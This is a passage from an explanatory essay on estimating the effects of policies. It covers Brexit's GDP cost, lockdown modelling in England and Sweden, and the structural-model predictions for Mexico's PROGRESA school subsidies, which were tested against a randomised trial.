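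Immigration also matters because Bloom and colleagues measure GDP per head, which can fall behind when the population grows. Jessop points to Canada, where immigration has been very high and GDP per head has grown more slowly than anywhere else in the G7, and complains that the paper hardly discusses immigration. He also doubts its estimate that Brexit reduced employment by 3 to 4 per cent. Unemployment has averaged little more than 4 per cent, so most of the missing workers would have had to come from people who weren't looking for work. They could also have come from abroad, but Springford and Spisak (2026), in *The costs of separation*, cite an estimate that the post-Brexit migration rules increased the number of foreign-born workers by about 207,000, or 0.6 per cent of the workforce. A shortage of migrants therefore looks like a weak explanation for lower employment, though a fall in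 employers' demand for labour could still have reduced it.

By then Springford called his think tank's synthetic controls "earlier" estimates and cited the 6 to 8 per cent figure alongside them. He and Spisak explain that Covid, the energy shock, high inflation and years of changing domestic policy have made the counterfactual harder to estimate. They remain confident about the direction of the effect but think its size is open to debate.

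### Comparing British firms with one another

Bloom and colleagues' best answer to these objections is an estimate that uses no foreign countries. They compare British firms that depended heavily on the EU before the referendum with firms that didn't. The data come from company accounts and from the Decision Maker Panel, a monthly business survey they set up in 2016. Just over 7,000 firms, which account for about a tenth of private-sector jobs, answered the questions needed for the comparison.

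Each firm receives an exposure score between 0 and 1. It is the average of six measures: the shares of its sales that went to the EU, its costs that were EU imports, its workers who were EU migrants, its sales that EU rules covered and its directors who were EU nationals, and whether it had an EU owner. The regression is a version of difference-in-differences:

growth of firm = β × exposure × (1 after the vote, 0 before) + the firm's usual growth + year effect + error

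The year effect absorbs anything that hits all firms equally, including a national recession. β measures how much more growth slowed at exposed firms than at the others. At a firm with the average exposure of 0.1, investment growth was 1.7 percentage points a year lower than it would otherwise have been, and employment growth and productivity growth were each about 0.5 points lower. By the financial year 2023/24, this had reduced investment by 12 per cent and employment and productivity by 3 to 4 per cent each. Together these imply a loss of about 6 per cent of GDP.

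An American boom can't explain this result. The pandemic is also a less likely explanation, because the firms most exposed to Brexit were not those that Covid hit hardest, and controlling for each firm's estimate of its Covid losses barely changed the figures.

The estimate assumes that exposed firms, which had been growing faster than others before 2016, would have kept that advantage without Brexit. If the advantage would have shrunk anyway, the estimate overstates the damage from Brexit. The productivity loss appears in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, but Bloom and colleagues found no significant effect of exposure on labour productivity or sales growth. They suggest that higher prices may have hidden a fall in the volume of sales.

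*The impact of Brexit on UK firms* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study by the same team, estimated that investment was already about 11 per cent lower after three years. At the newer estimate's rate of 1.7 points a year, the loss would have been only about 5 per cent by then. Both papers find a substantial loss, but they differ on when it happened.

Bloom and colleagues give two main reasons why the firm-level loss is smaller than the 8 per cent from the country comparison. First, the regression treats firms with no direct EU exposure, just under a fifth of the sample, as unaffected. Those firms may also have lost business as customers became more cautious or suppliers ran into trouble, and the year effect absorbs any loss that all firms share. Lower wages and interest rates would have helped some of them, so correcting for these effects could in principle raise or lower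 the estimate. Second, the country comparison includes everything else that set Britain apart, such as its budgets and its experience of the pandemic. The firm data also end about a year earlier. The two figures support each other because they rest on different comparisons, but they would be equally close if the true loss were 6 per cent and unrelated shocks had added the other two points. Bloom and colleagues plan to build a model of the whole economy to find out how much of the difference comes from effects on unexposed firms.

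### Revisions to British GDP

The estimated loss also depends on the measured size of the British economy, which statisticians keep revising. *The macro impact of Brexit*, an unsigned interactive replication of the country comparison, uses Office for National Statistics data issued after the revisions of September 2025. British GDP per head in the year to early 2025 was 104.3 in the original paper (start of 2016 = 100) and is about 105.3 in the newer data. Each of the five estimated losses therefore shrinks by about one point, so an average of 8 per cent becomes roughly 7.

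A routine update of the national accounts, not a decision about comparators, removed an eighth of the estimated effect. Further revisions could restore that eighth or remove more, although evaluators usually treat the outcome of the chosen policy as known.

### Regions and districts

If Brexit caused the loss, it should be largest in the places that traded most with the EU. In *Measuring the Regional Economic Cost of Brexit*, Alabrese, Edenhofer and colleagues (2026) built synthetic controls for about 360 local districts, as well as for larger regions and the four UK nations. Their main outcome is gross value added, the value of what an area produces minus the goods and services used up in producing it.

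The study tries every combination of five sources of comparators: European regions, American states, and the countries of the G20, the OECD and the EU. This gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 donor pools. The study tests each pool by pretending that Brexit happened between 2010 and 2013 and measuring how well the synthetic control predicts the years up to 2015. It then ranks the pools and gives each a weight proportional to e^(−0.25 × rank), so the best pool gets 22 per cent of the total and the top five share 71 per cent. Since the weights use only data from before the referendum, nobody can choose them to produce a large or small loss. However, the ranking favours pools that predicted the calm early 2010s well, and it does not test how accurate their predictions would be during a pandemic or an energy crisis.

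About 70 per cent of districts produced less than their synthetic controls, including 93 per cent of those in Scotland and 85 per cent in London. These percentages are provisional, because a footnote in the June version still marks them for checking against the results. Losses were larger in areas more open to trade, as expected if trade barriers caused them. Covid death rates did not explain which areas lost most. Areas with a higher Leave vote tended to lose slightly less, though the correlation is weak.

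Northern Ireland is the most useful comparison. It had the same national government and currency as the rest of the UK and went through the same pandemic, but it kept access to parts of the EU single market. Its output did not fall below its synthetic control, and 93 per cent of its districts did better than theirs. This is evidence against blaming the whole British shortfall on national policy or energy prices. But its special trading terms took effect only in 2021, so they would not have protected its firms from the uncertainty of the preceding years, which Bloom and colleagues consider a major cause of the damage elsewhere.

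The national results are less reassuring because they vary with the measure of output. Alabrese and colleagues estimate a loss of 3 to 5 points by 2025 using quarterly GDP, but 7 to 8 per cent by 2023 using annual value added. They suggest the estimates differ because the annual series has a longer sample and captures sectors that GDP may not fully represent. This isn't convincing, since GDP is meant to cover the same production. The difference is larger than the one between Bloom and colleagues' country and firm estimates, even though it arises within one paper using one method.

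### Grading the economists of 2016

Before the referendum, many economists said publicly that leaving would make Britain poorer. The International Monetary Fund collected their forecasts in June 2016, and the average was a long-run loss of about 4 per cent of GDP. Checking that forecast requires an estimate of how Britain's economy would have done if it had stayed in the EU, and how accurate the forecast looks depends on the estimate used.

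| Estimate used for grading | Date | Loss (%) | The forecast of 4 per cent was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born and colleagues | End of 2018 | 1.7–2.5 | Too pessimistic so far |
| Bloom and colleagues | 2021 | 4–6 | About right, or slightly optimistic |
| Springford, in CER | Mid-2022 | 5.5 | Too optimistic |
| Portes, in CER | Panel reported in 2023 | About 2.5 | Too pessimistic |
| Alabrese and colleagues, annual output | 2023 | 7–8 | Much too optimistic |
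| Alabrese and colleagues, quarterly GDP | 2025 | 3–5 | About right |
| Bloom and colleagues | End of 2025 | 6–8 | Too optimistic by a third to a half |

The economists do well on direction, since almost every estimate shows a loss. The exceptions are Gudgin's view that the loss was negligible and the comparison with France and Germany. On size, we can't tell from the table whether a forecast was good or missed by half. An average also hides how much individual forecasters disagreed. Springford reports that the studies behind the official 4 per cent estimate from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, ranged from 1.8 to 10 per cent.

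The close match in 2021, which Bloom and colleagues emphasise, may be partly a coincidence. Most forecasters expected new trade barriers to reduce trade and, through it, productivity. Those barriers took effect only in January 2021, and research that Bloom and colleagues cite finds no significant fall in goods trade with the EU before then. Most of the loss up to that point must have had other causes, chiefly uncertainty and the cost of preparing, which they say the forecasts left out. A long-run forecast about trade thus matched a five-year loss that was mostly not caused by trade barriers. If the full effect of the barriers was added to this loss, the forecasters were too optimistic about the total but may have been right about trade.

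The 6 to 8 per cent estimate is for GDP and includes losses of employment and investment, while the OBR's official forecast of 4 per cent is for long-run productivity. Bloomberg's *Brexit Hit to UK Economy Double Official Estimate, Study Finds* (2025) contrasts the two figures despite this difference. Bloom and colleagues' own estimate for productivity is 3 to 4 per cent, close to the OBR's.

Forecasters also had to guess what kind of Brexit would follow. Alabrese and colleagues argue that the eventual agreement restricted services and the movement of people much more than many early forecasts assumed, and Bloom and colleagues add that few expected the process to take so long. An economist who predicted a small loss if Britain stayed in the single market may have been right, but Britain left it, so testing that forecast would require another counterfactual estimate.

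## Lockdowns in England and Sweden: epidemic models and comparison countries

On 16 March 2020 the British government advised people to avoid social contact, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported that the order should have come a week earlier. In its executive summary, the inquiry said modelling had "established" that this would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* also gives the figure of 23,000.

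Researchers at Imperial College London made the estimate by simulating the English epidemic as it happened and then again with earlier restrictions, without using comparison countries. The same group's forecasts had helped to justify the lockdown, so the group was partly assessing its own advice, as had happened with the American stimulus of 2009.

### The simulation of the English epidemic

Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, describe the model. It treats each of England's seven health service regions separately and divides the population into five-year age groups, care home residents and care home workers. Within each group, people move between compartments. They start as susceptible, become exposed (infected but not yet infectious), then infectious, and finally recover or die. Some pass through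 hospital compartments for general wards and intensive care. Each day's new infections follow from a simple relationship:

new infections = transmission rate × contacts between susceptible and infectious people

Because the transmission rate can't be observed directly, Knock and colleagues estimated it, along with the model's other unknowns, by looking for values that reproduced the records of deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, swab tests and antibodies in donated blood. From these values they calculated R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. They estimated that R was 2.8 at the start of the epidemic and 0.68 in the middle of the first lockdown.

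To simulate a different policy, they kept the fitted values, changed the dates of the restrictions and ran the model again.

| Start of lockdown | Deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| 23 March | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

The first two rows differ by 23,000 deaths. Subtracting the ends of the interval from 48,600 instead gives a range of about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths. Even that range assumes the model's structure is right. The count also stops on 1 July, and Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn restrictions.

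### Why one week makes so much difference

If infections double every *d* days, they multiply by 2^(7/*d*) in a week. The number of deaths that a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented therefore depends on how fast infections were growing during that week.

Suppose that new infections doubled every week until 16 March, reaching 100,000 in the final week, and halve every week under lockdown. By 16 March, 100,000 + 50,000 + 25,000 + … = 200,000 people have caught the virus. If lockdown starts that day, another 50,000 + 25,000 + … = 100,000 catch it, for a total of 300,000.

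Now suppose the government gives only advice in the first week. If people ignore it, infections double to 200,000 that week and another 200,000 follow under lockdown, bringing the total to 600,000. But if the advice keeps infections level at 100,000 that week, only another 100,000 follow, bringing the total to 400,000. In the second case, an earlier lockdown would have prevented a quarter of infections instead of half.

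| Infections during the week of advice | Total infections | Prevented by moving only the lockdown | Prevented by moving advice and lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 600,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Rise by half | 500,000 | 40% | 50% |
| Stay level | 400,000 | 25% | 50% |
| Fall by a quarter | 350,000 | 14% | 50% |

The last column never changes because moving both measures removes a week of unrestrained growth, during which infections would have doubled, and so halves all later infections. It depends on how fast infections grew before the advice. If infections had doubled every five days, moving both measures would have prevented 62 per cent of them, and if they had doubled every three and a half days, 75 per cent.

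Knock and colleagues' reduction of 47 per cent, calculated from their rounded figures, matches a doubling time of about seven and a half days. Their estimate that a week's delay would have multiplied deaths by 2.7 matches a doubling time of just under five days. The full model has no single growth rate, because it follows seven regions at different stages and simulates separate outbreaks in care homes, but it shows the same sensitivity to an early start. Extending the lockdown by two weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December, far fewer than starting it a week earlier.

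### The regulator's letter and the Inquiry's reply

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in Britain, wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026. Its director general, Humpherson (2026), objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* to how the executive summary presented the modelling, though he did not question the Inquiry's conclusions about when to lock down. He said that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of the 48 per cent figure, and that the summary attributed the whole reduction to an earlier mandatory lockdown. Neil Ferguson, the Imperial epidemiologist who had given evidence on the model, confirmed to the regulator that the simulation also moved the voluntary measures forward by a week, so that the advice came on 9 March and the lockdown on 16 March. Humpherson acknowledged that the original paper had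 not said this explicitly.

Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted the first objection in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He said that "established" was too definitive and that the full report used more careful language, such as "estimated" and "could have". He promised stronger checks on the statistics in later summaries and said the Inquiry would publish his letter alongside the report. He wrote that the Inquiry's overall finding stood because it rested on all the evidence and not on one model. On the second objection, he replied that the paper hadn't made the voluntary measures clear and that Ferguson's confirmation did not change the position.

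This doesn't adequately answer the second objection. The Inquiry can express doubt about an estimate by giving a range, but a range doesn't correct a mistake about which policy the estimate describes. In the example above, moving both measures prevents half of all infections, while moving the lockdown alone may prevent a quarter or less. The real difference could be smaller, and Knock and colleagues' main results don't include a run in which only the lockdown moves. The distinction also matters to the Inquiry's argument, because its summary says that earlier restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. In that case, much of the benefit could have come from earlier advice.

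### Transmission rates that change on policy dates

Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, has made the most detailed criticism of the model. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the version that Imperial released in 2020. In that version, the transmission rate follows straight lines between 12 dates on which the government announced or changed a policy, so its slope can change only on those dates. The dates include 16, 23 and 25 March 2020, but not 13 March, when people with symptoms had to start isolating, or 20 March, when schools and pubs closed. If people became more cautious between these dates, the model can represent that only by adjusting the slope of an entire line.

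Wood and Wit replaced the straight lines with a flexible curve that can bend at any time. This lowered the estimate of R on the eve of the March lockdown from well above 1 to about 1. They also changed two delays that they believed Imperial had taken wrongly from its sources. They lengthened the average time from infection to symptoms from 4.6 to 5.8 days, and from symptoms to hospital from 4 to 6.5 days. For the second delay, Imperial had used a median where the model needed a mean. With longer delays, the same hospital admissions must come from earlier infections, so the estimated peak in infections moves earlier. With these changes, they estimated that R had probably fallen below 1 some days before both the March and the November lockdowns. Allowing the curve to bend much more sharply made little difference to the estimated timing in March.

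Separate evidence comes from REACT-2, a study that tested a random sample of people in England for antibodies and asked those who tested positive when their symptoms had begun. Allowing for the time from infection to symptoms, Wood and Wit calculate that infections peaked about nine days before the March lockdown. Some of these people had probably mistaken another winter illness for Covid, which would make the estimated peak too early. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) accept that this happened but argue that such cases were too few to explain the whole decline before lockdown.

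Wood and Wit offer no replacement for the 23,000 estimate because they argue that the model can't support one. One reason is that its transmission rate also absorbs the effects of weather and people's own decisions, whose timing would not have changed with the policy. They also object to the comparison between the two runs. When fitting the model, the software repeatedly selects simulated epidemics that stay close to the data, which it can't do for an alternative history because no such data exist. Before trusting the difference between the runs, an evaluator would want to know that the model could reproduce the real epidemic without this selection, and Imperial's 2020 report did not check this.

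Knock and colleagues addressed some of these points in the version they published in July 2021. They shortened the assumed time between one infection and the next, and their estimate of R in London now fell below 1 before lockdown. But they kept the 12 dates and, according to Wood and Wit, the disputed delays. Knock and colleagues stress that they combined many sources of data, so no single flawed series could determine the result. They add that other British studies also found that only national lockdowns consistently brought R below 1. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the models share an assumption. Another influential British model, from the Medical Research Council's unit in Cambridge, did not allow the transmission rate to change before lockdown. According to Wood and colleagues, this guaranteed that estimated infections would rise until then.

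If infections were already falling by 23 March, the bottom row of the table applies. An earlier stay-at-home order would still have saved lives, but far fewer than the Inquiry's summary implies. The criticism matters less for the estimate of moving both measures earlier, provided people would have followed the advice as closely on 9 March as they did on 16 March. That is uncertain because England's first Covid death was on 5 March, and people who were responding to the news as well as to the government would have had less reason to stay at home a week earlier.

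### How a European model treated Sweden

An earlier Imperial study, by Flaxman and co-authors in *Nature* (2020), used a stronger version of the same assumption. It concluded that government measures in 11 European countries had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May and that lockdown had cut transmission by 81 per cent. *The coronavirus response* describes how quickly these numbers spread, and reports that the Belgian state cited the study in court to defend its policy.

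In that model, new infections are R multiplied by a weighted sum of recent infections. R stays constant until a government introduces a measure, and can then jump to a new level. Most governments introduced several measures within days of one another, so their effects are hard to separate in the data. Wood (2021) explains in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* that Flaxman and co-authors dealt with this by making the model favour a few large jumps over several small ones. If R really fell from 2.8 to 0.7 in gradual stages over two weeks, such a model would tend to attribute most of the fall to one measure.

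It is hard to tell from daily deaths which version is right. In the distribution Wood and colleagues use, the median time from infection to death is 23 days, but about one death in 20 comes less than 9 or more than 59 days after infection. The deaths on any one day therefore result from infections spread over many weeks, so a sudden fall in transmission can produce much the same death curve as a gradual one.

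Sweden should have been a useful test of whether lockdowns were needed, because it banned large gatherings and gave advice but never ordered people to stay at home. Flaxman and co-authors, however, modelled Sweden's last measure as a lockdown. They also let the effect of lockdown vary more between countries than the effects of other measures. The model could therefore attribute the fall in Swedish infections to that last measure, so the one country without a lockdown could not count as evidence against the need for one.

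The model also keeps R constant after lockdown, which Wood and colleagues regard as a serious fault. Soon after a lockdown begins, most infected people are at home and infect few others, so the average R is low. Once the virus has spread through their households, key workers, who still have to meet people, make up a growing share of infections, and the average rises again. If a model can't reproduce this rise, its other estimates are distorted to fit the data. When Wood replaced the jumps in R with a smooth curve for England, the model showed infections falling before lockdown.

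Wood and colleagues also estimated infections from daily deaths in ten European countries. In most waves, infections peaked before a lockdown or fell without one, though the first Belgian and second Italian lockdowns coincided with the turning point. The evidence from R is weaker, because R was clearly below 1 before the first lockdown only in England, Italy and the Netherlands. They also argue more generally that governments use lockdown as a last resort while deaths are still rising. Since every wave eventually ends, deaths will rise before a lockdown and fall after it, whether or not the lockdown caused the fall. They accept that lockdowns reduced infections further, and dispute only that lockdowns were necessary to reverse the waves.

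Forecasts for places that did not lock down offer a more direct check. Early in 2020 an Imperial team predicted about 35,000 first-wave deaths in Sweden if the whole population practised social distancing without a full lockdown. Of the team's scenarios, this was the closest to Swedish policy, but Sweden had fewer than 6,000 deaths. In December 2021 British modellers projected how many hospital beds Covid patients would fill if the government did not lock down against the Omicron variant. It didn't, and patients filled fewer beds than in the projections its advisers had emphasised. One team had also published a scenario in which Omicron was a tenth as severe as the previous variant, and the actual outcome fell in the lower part of that scenario's range. Neither forecast used the model behind the 23,000 figure, so these failures don't refute it. But they show that models can greatly overestimate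 infections when a government relies on advice, and how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented depends largely on how fast infections grow under advice.

### What a lockdown would have done in Sweden

Researchers have also estimated what would have happened if Sweden had locked down. Other countries can supply the comparison here, because most of Europe did lock down. In *The lockdown effect*, Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021) built a synthetic Sweden from Norway and 12 western EU countries, all of which had locked down. Born and Müller had earlier used the same method to estimate the cost of the Brexit vote.

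Because the virus reached the countries at different times, the study counted days from when each country passed one recorded infection per million people. It weighted the comparison countries to match Sweden's growth in recorded infections over the first 13 days, its population, the share of its people over 65 and the share living in towns. Denmark received 30.0 per cent of the weight, the Netherlands 25.8, Finland 25.3, Norway 15.0 and Spain 3.9. The weighted average represents Sweden under a nine-week lockdown from 15 March to 17 May.

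By 1 September, the synthetic Sweden had 75 per cent fewer infections than the real one and 48 per cent fewer deaths. Since recorded infections depend on testing, Born and colleagues built a second synthetic Sweden that matched early deaths. Belgium now received 57.5 per cent of the weight, Portugal 25.0 and Finland 17.4. This version had 38 per cent fewer deaths than the real Sweden, 3,573 instead of 5,795, but only 27 per cent fewer infections. Their abstract reports the 75 per cent reduction in infections from the first version alongside the 38 per cent reduction in deaths from the second.

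In *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden*, Latour, Peracchi and Spagnolo (2022) used almost the same donor pool but left out France and Spain, whose daily figures included large corrections and negative numbers. They also chose new weights for each outcome. One outcome was a count of deaths they adjusted to match excess mortality, the number of deaths above the average of the previous five years.

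| Synthetic Sweden | Change in infections | Change in deaths | Measured up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born and colleagues, matched on infections | −75% | −48% | 1 September |
| Born and colleagues, matched on deaths | −27% | −38% | 1 September |
| Latour and colleagues, recorded deaths | – | −47% | 30 June |
| Latour and colleagues, adjusted deaths | – | −43% | 30 June |

The estimates for deaths are less stable than their closeness in the table suggests. When Born and colleagues removed the Netherlands from the first donor pool, the reduction in deaths fell to 26 per cent, or about 1,500 lives. When they removed Finland instead, it rose to 82 per cent, or about 4,700 lives. The California study had 19 years of cigarette sales with which to match California to a mixture of other states, whereas the Swedish study had only 13 days of recorded cases. Those days show how fast cases were rising,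 but not how a country's care homes or hospitals would cope a month later. Sweden diverged from its synthetic control by far more than any donor country did in placebo tests but, as with Brexit, that doesn't prove that the policy caused the gap.

The two studies differ on how soon a lockdown would have worked. Born and colleagues found no visible effect for three to four weeks and suggest that Swedes' voluntary caution may partly explain the delay. Latour and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to testing. In March Sweden tested mostly medical staff and people ill enough to need hospital, so many infections were not counted, and it did not offer tests to everyone until June. When they used the share of tests that were positive, Sweden's figure rose above that of its synthetic control after about seven days, and some of their daily measures diverged sooner.

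Low testing is a convincing explanation for much of the delay. An effect within a few days is harder to believe, because Latour and colleagues assume about a week between infection and symptoms. A gap this early may come from differences between the countries before the lockdowns, or from who was getting tested. The data on deaths don't establish the timing either. Latour and colleagues allowed 18 days between symptoms and death, and when they allowed another week, the effect appeared much sooner.

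### Voluntary caution and the meaning of "no lockdown"

Born and colleagues used Google location data to compare people's movements. Swedes travelled less, went to work and restaurants less often and spent more time at home, and they began doing so before the lockdown would have started. People in the synthetic Sweden made the same changes to a greater extent. The study's estimates therefore compare a lockdown with the precautions Swedes were already taking. Flaxman and co-authors attributed the whole fall in transmission to government measures, so their estimate included whatever people would have done anyway. This helps explain why Flaxman and co-authors credited the measures with preventing about 95 per cent of deaths, compared with the 38 to 48 per cent that Born and colleagues found for a Swedish lockdown.

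The "lockdown" in these comparisons is also a mixture of policies. On a 100-point index of government strictness, Sweden scored 42 and the first synthetic Sweden 68. Finland, which makes up a quarter of that synthetic Sweden, scored only 56 and advised people to stay at home without ordering them to. The version that matches deaths relies heavily on Belgium, which was stricter, and its weighted score is about 76. The two versions estimate the effects of different policies, so their estimates could differ even if both were accurate.

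The Swedish studies estimate the effect of having a lockdown at all, while the English model estimates the effect of starting both advice and lockdown a week earlier. The Swedish results therefore do not confirm the English figure of 48 per cent, although the percentages are similar.

Born and colleagues acknowledge that Swedes may have been more careful because they saw the rest of Europe locking down. If so, Sweden would have had more deaths had its neighbours stayed open, and the gap with the synthetic Sweden would have been larger. This hardly matters for judging the Swedish government's decision, since Sweden's neighbours were going to lock down regardless. But it means Sweden's record can't show how a Europe without lockdowns would have fared.

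## School subsidies in Mexico and airline mergers in the United States: structural models checked against results

In 1997 the Mexican government began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school. The programme, PROGRESA, was new to the country, so there were no earlier Mexican data on the effect of such payments. The government introduced it first in randomly chosen villages, which let economists predict its effect using only families that had received nothing, then compare the prediction with the measured effect. Nobody could test the model of the English lockdown this way. Economists who simulate airline mergers can make a rougher comparison between the fares they predict and the fares passengers paid afterwards.

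PROGRESA paid families a monthly sum for each child who attended at least 85 per cent of school days. The payment rose from 70 pesos (about $7) in third grade to 225 for boys and 255 for girls in ninth grade. Of the 506 villages in the trial, 320 started in 1998 and the other 186 started about two years later.

### How lower wages can stand in for a subsidy

Schooling was already free up to ninth grade, so researchers couldn't use differences in price to estimate how families would respond to a subsidy. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, instead use differences in children's wages between villages. A child at school can't earn, so the lost wage is what schooling costs the family.

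Take a family with income y from the parents and one child, who either attends school (s = 1) or works for a wage w (s = 0). The family can spend:

spending = y + w(1 − s)

A subsidy t, payable only if the child attends, adds ts to the budget. Since ts equals t − t(1 − s), the new budget can be rearranged:

spending = y + w(1 − s) + ts = (y + t) + (w − t)(1 − s)

This is the first equation with y + t in place of y and w − t in place of w, so a family offered the subsidy faces the same choice as an unsubsidised family with income y + t and child wage w − t.

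In the following example, family A has the median parental income in Todd and Wolpin's data and lives where a labourer earns the median wage. The subsidy is the amount for a boy in seventh grade.

| Pesos per month | Spending if the child attends school | Spending if the child works |
|---|---|---|
| Family A: income 660, child wage 550, no subsidy | 660 | 1,210 |
| Family A with a subsidy of 200 | 860 | 1,210 |
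| Family B: income 860, child wage 350, no subsidy | 860 | 1,210 |

With the subsidy, family A has the same two options as family B. Suppose that, without a subsidy, 60 per cent of families like A and 68 per cent of families like B send their child to school. If both groups value schooling equally on average, the subsidy should raise attendance among families like A by eight percentage points. The researcher can predict this without knowing how much parents value schooling.

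The method works only if the data include families like B. The lowest monthly wage in the data was 330 pesos, so a child who could earn 400 and would receive 200 has no close match. Todd and Wolpin had to leave out about a tenth of the children for this reason, and would have had to leave out more with a larger subsidy.

It also fails if children can stay at home without working. With a child at home, family A has 660 pesos even with the subsidy on offer, while family B has 860, so the two no longer face the same choice. This matters most for girls. In 1997, among the landless families that Todd and Wolpin studied in other work, 44 per cent of 15-year-old girls were at home and 16 per cent worked for pay. To include this option, researchers have to specify how parents value money, schooling and a child's time at home, which requires a full structural model.

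### The Lucas critique and what has to stay fixed

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people respond to the new rules. This became known as the Lucas critique. In the Mexican villages, the subsidy changed what families gained from schooling at every level of child wages, so it shifted the whole curve relating school attendance to those wages. A forecast based on the curve from before the programme would have predicted no change in attendance in 1998, because the subsidy left wages as they were.

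A structural model is meant to avoid this by estimating the preferences behind the curve. It assumes that those preferences stay the same under the new policy, which is called policy invariance, or structural invariance. Todd and Wolpin's 2023 survey, *The Best of Both Worlds*, calls this assumption critical for evaluating a programme before anyone has tried it. The assumption could fail if, for example, parents started to value schooling more because the government was paying for it, and data from before the programme wouldn't reveal that.

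The survey describes how the assumption seems to have failed in the same programme after it reached Mexican cities. Angelucci and Attanasio used a standard model of food demand, in which households spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer. It predicted that the payments would reduce this share, but the share rose. The payments went to women, and the two economists suspect that this gave the women more say over spending. Among households headed by single women, the model's estimates were stable before and after the programme. The standard model treated a household's preferences as fixed, but they were probably the result of bargaining between husband and wife, which the policy changed.

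### Predicted and measured effects on attendance

Todd and Wolpin tested the wage-matching method using only families in the control villages. They took the local labourer's wage as the child's potential earnings and ignored the option of staying at home.

| Children | Measured effect on enrolment (percentage points) | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Boys aged 12–13 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Boys aged 14–15 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
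| Girls aged 12–13 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Girls aged 14–15 | 14.8 | 9.9 |

For girls the predictions are reasonable, though a third too low for the older group. For boys aged 12 to 15 as a whole, the measured and predicted effects are 2.1 and 2.8 points, though the paper's text and table differ on which is which. These figures are close only because two errors offset each other. The method missed the effect on younger boys entirely and predicted more than three times the measured effect on older boys.

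Their full structural model is more ambitious. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model of Child Schooling and Fertility*, assume that a married couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 should attend school, stay at home or, from the age of 12, work. Parents care about spending, the number of children they have, their children's education and their help at home. They also plan ahead:

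value of an option = satisfaction this year + discount factor × expected value of the best choices from next year on

A computer solves the model backwards, from when the wife is 59 to the wedding, and searches for the preferences that best explain the families' observed choices. Todd and Wolpin used data on about 3,300 landless families, from the control villages in 1997 and 1998 and from the other villages only in 1997, before any payments. They then added the subsidy to the budgets of families in the other villages and predicted school attendance there in 1998.

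| Subsidised children, 1998 | Actual attendance (%) | Predicted attendance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–13 | 86.9 | 85.7 |
| Girls aged 14–15 | 57.3 | 51.3 |
| All girls aged 12–15 | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| Boys aged 12–13 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| Boys aged 14–15 | 61.2 | 65.6 |
| All boys aged 12–15 | 76.3 | 77.1 |

The totals for each sex are within a percentage point. Todd and Wolpin conclude that the predictions closely match the trial results, and they repeat this conclusion in the published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006).

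But attendance is an easy test, because most of these children would have gone to school anyway. In the control villages, 72.5 per cent of boys did, so a forecast of no effect would have missed boys' attendance under the subsidy by only about four points. Predicting the size of the effect is harder. Both the measured and predicted effects are given below as ranges. Todd and Wolpin calculated the measured effects in three ways: against the control villages, against the previous year, and against both. They also made a separate prediction for each of three groups of unsubsidised children.

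| Children | Measured effect (percentage points) | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 7.9–11.5 | 6.4–10.1 |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 3.1–6.8 | 7.7–10.8 |
| Girls aged 12–15, behind in school | 12.7–14.5 | 8.2–10.7 |
| Boys aged 12–15, behind in school | 4.0–7.4 | 10.6–11.8 |
| Girls aged 13–15, behind but finished primary school | 7.1–21.2 | 16.2–25.9 |
| Boys aged 13–15, behind but finished primary school | 0.8–5.7 | 13.7–19.0 |

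The model predicts the effect well for girls in general. Todd and Wolpin acknowledge that it is less accurate for boys, for whom it predicts roughly twice the measured effect. Its error is largest for boys who had finished primary school late, who were among the children most likely to drop out and so of most interest to the government.

The trial may account for some of the discrepancy. When it included families with land, the estimated effects for boys were larger and about the same as those for girls. The landless sample is also small, with 262 boys in the subsidised villages and 182 in the control villages. Comparing these two groups gives an estimate of 3.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly −4 to 12 from sampling error alone. The trial's result for boys is therefore consistent with the model's prediction, but also with no effect.

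Holding back the treated families is meant to stop researchers from adjusting a model until it gives the right answer. Todd and Wolpin's survey describes Schorfheide and Wolpin's formal argument for the practice, in which a policymaker hires two modellers who each want their own model to look good. If they can see all the data, they adjust their models to fit it. In a numerical example, the policymaker does best by withholding half the sample and showing the modellers only the treatment group or only the control group.

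In the Mexican case, Todd and Wolpin fitted their model without the subsidised families, but they may still have been influenced by the trial's results. Their paper is dated 2002, and studies had reported the trial's effects on enrolment by 2000, including one that Todd co-wrote. There is no sign that they adjusted the model to match those effects, and its errors for boys suggest that they didn't.

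### The schedule that the model recommended

Nearly all Mexican children attended third to fifth grade without a subsidy, so payments for those grades mostly gave families extra income. Todd and Wolpin used the model to simulate a schedule that paid nothing before sixth grade and 1.43 times the original amount from sixth grade on.

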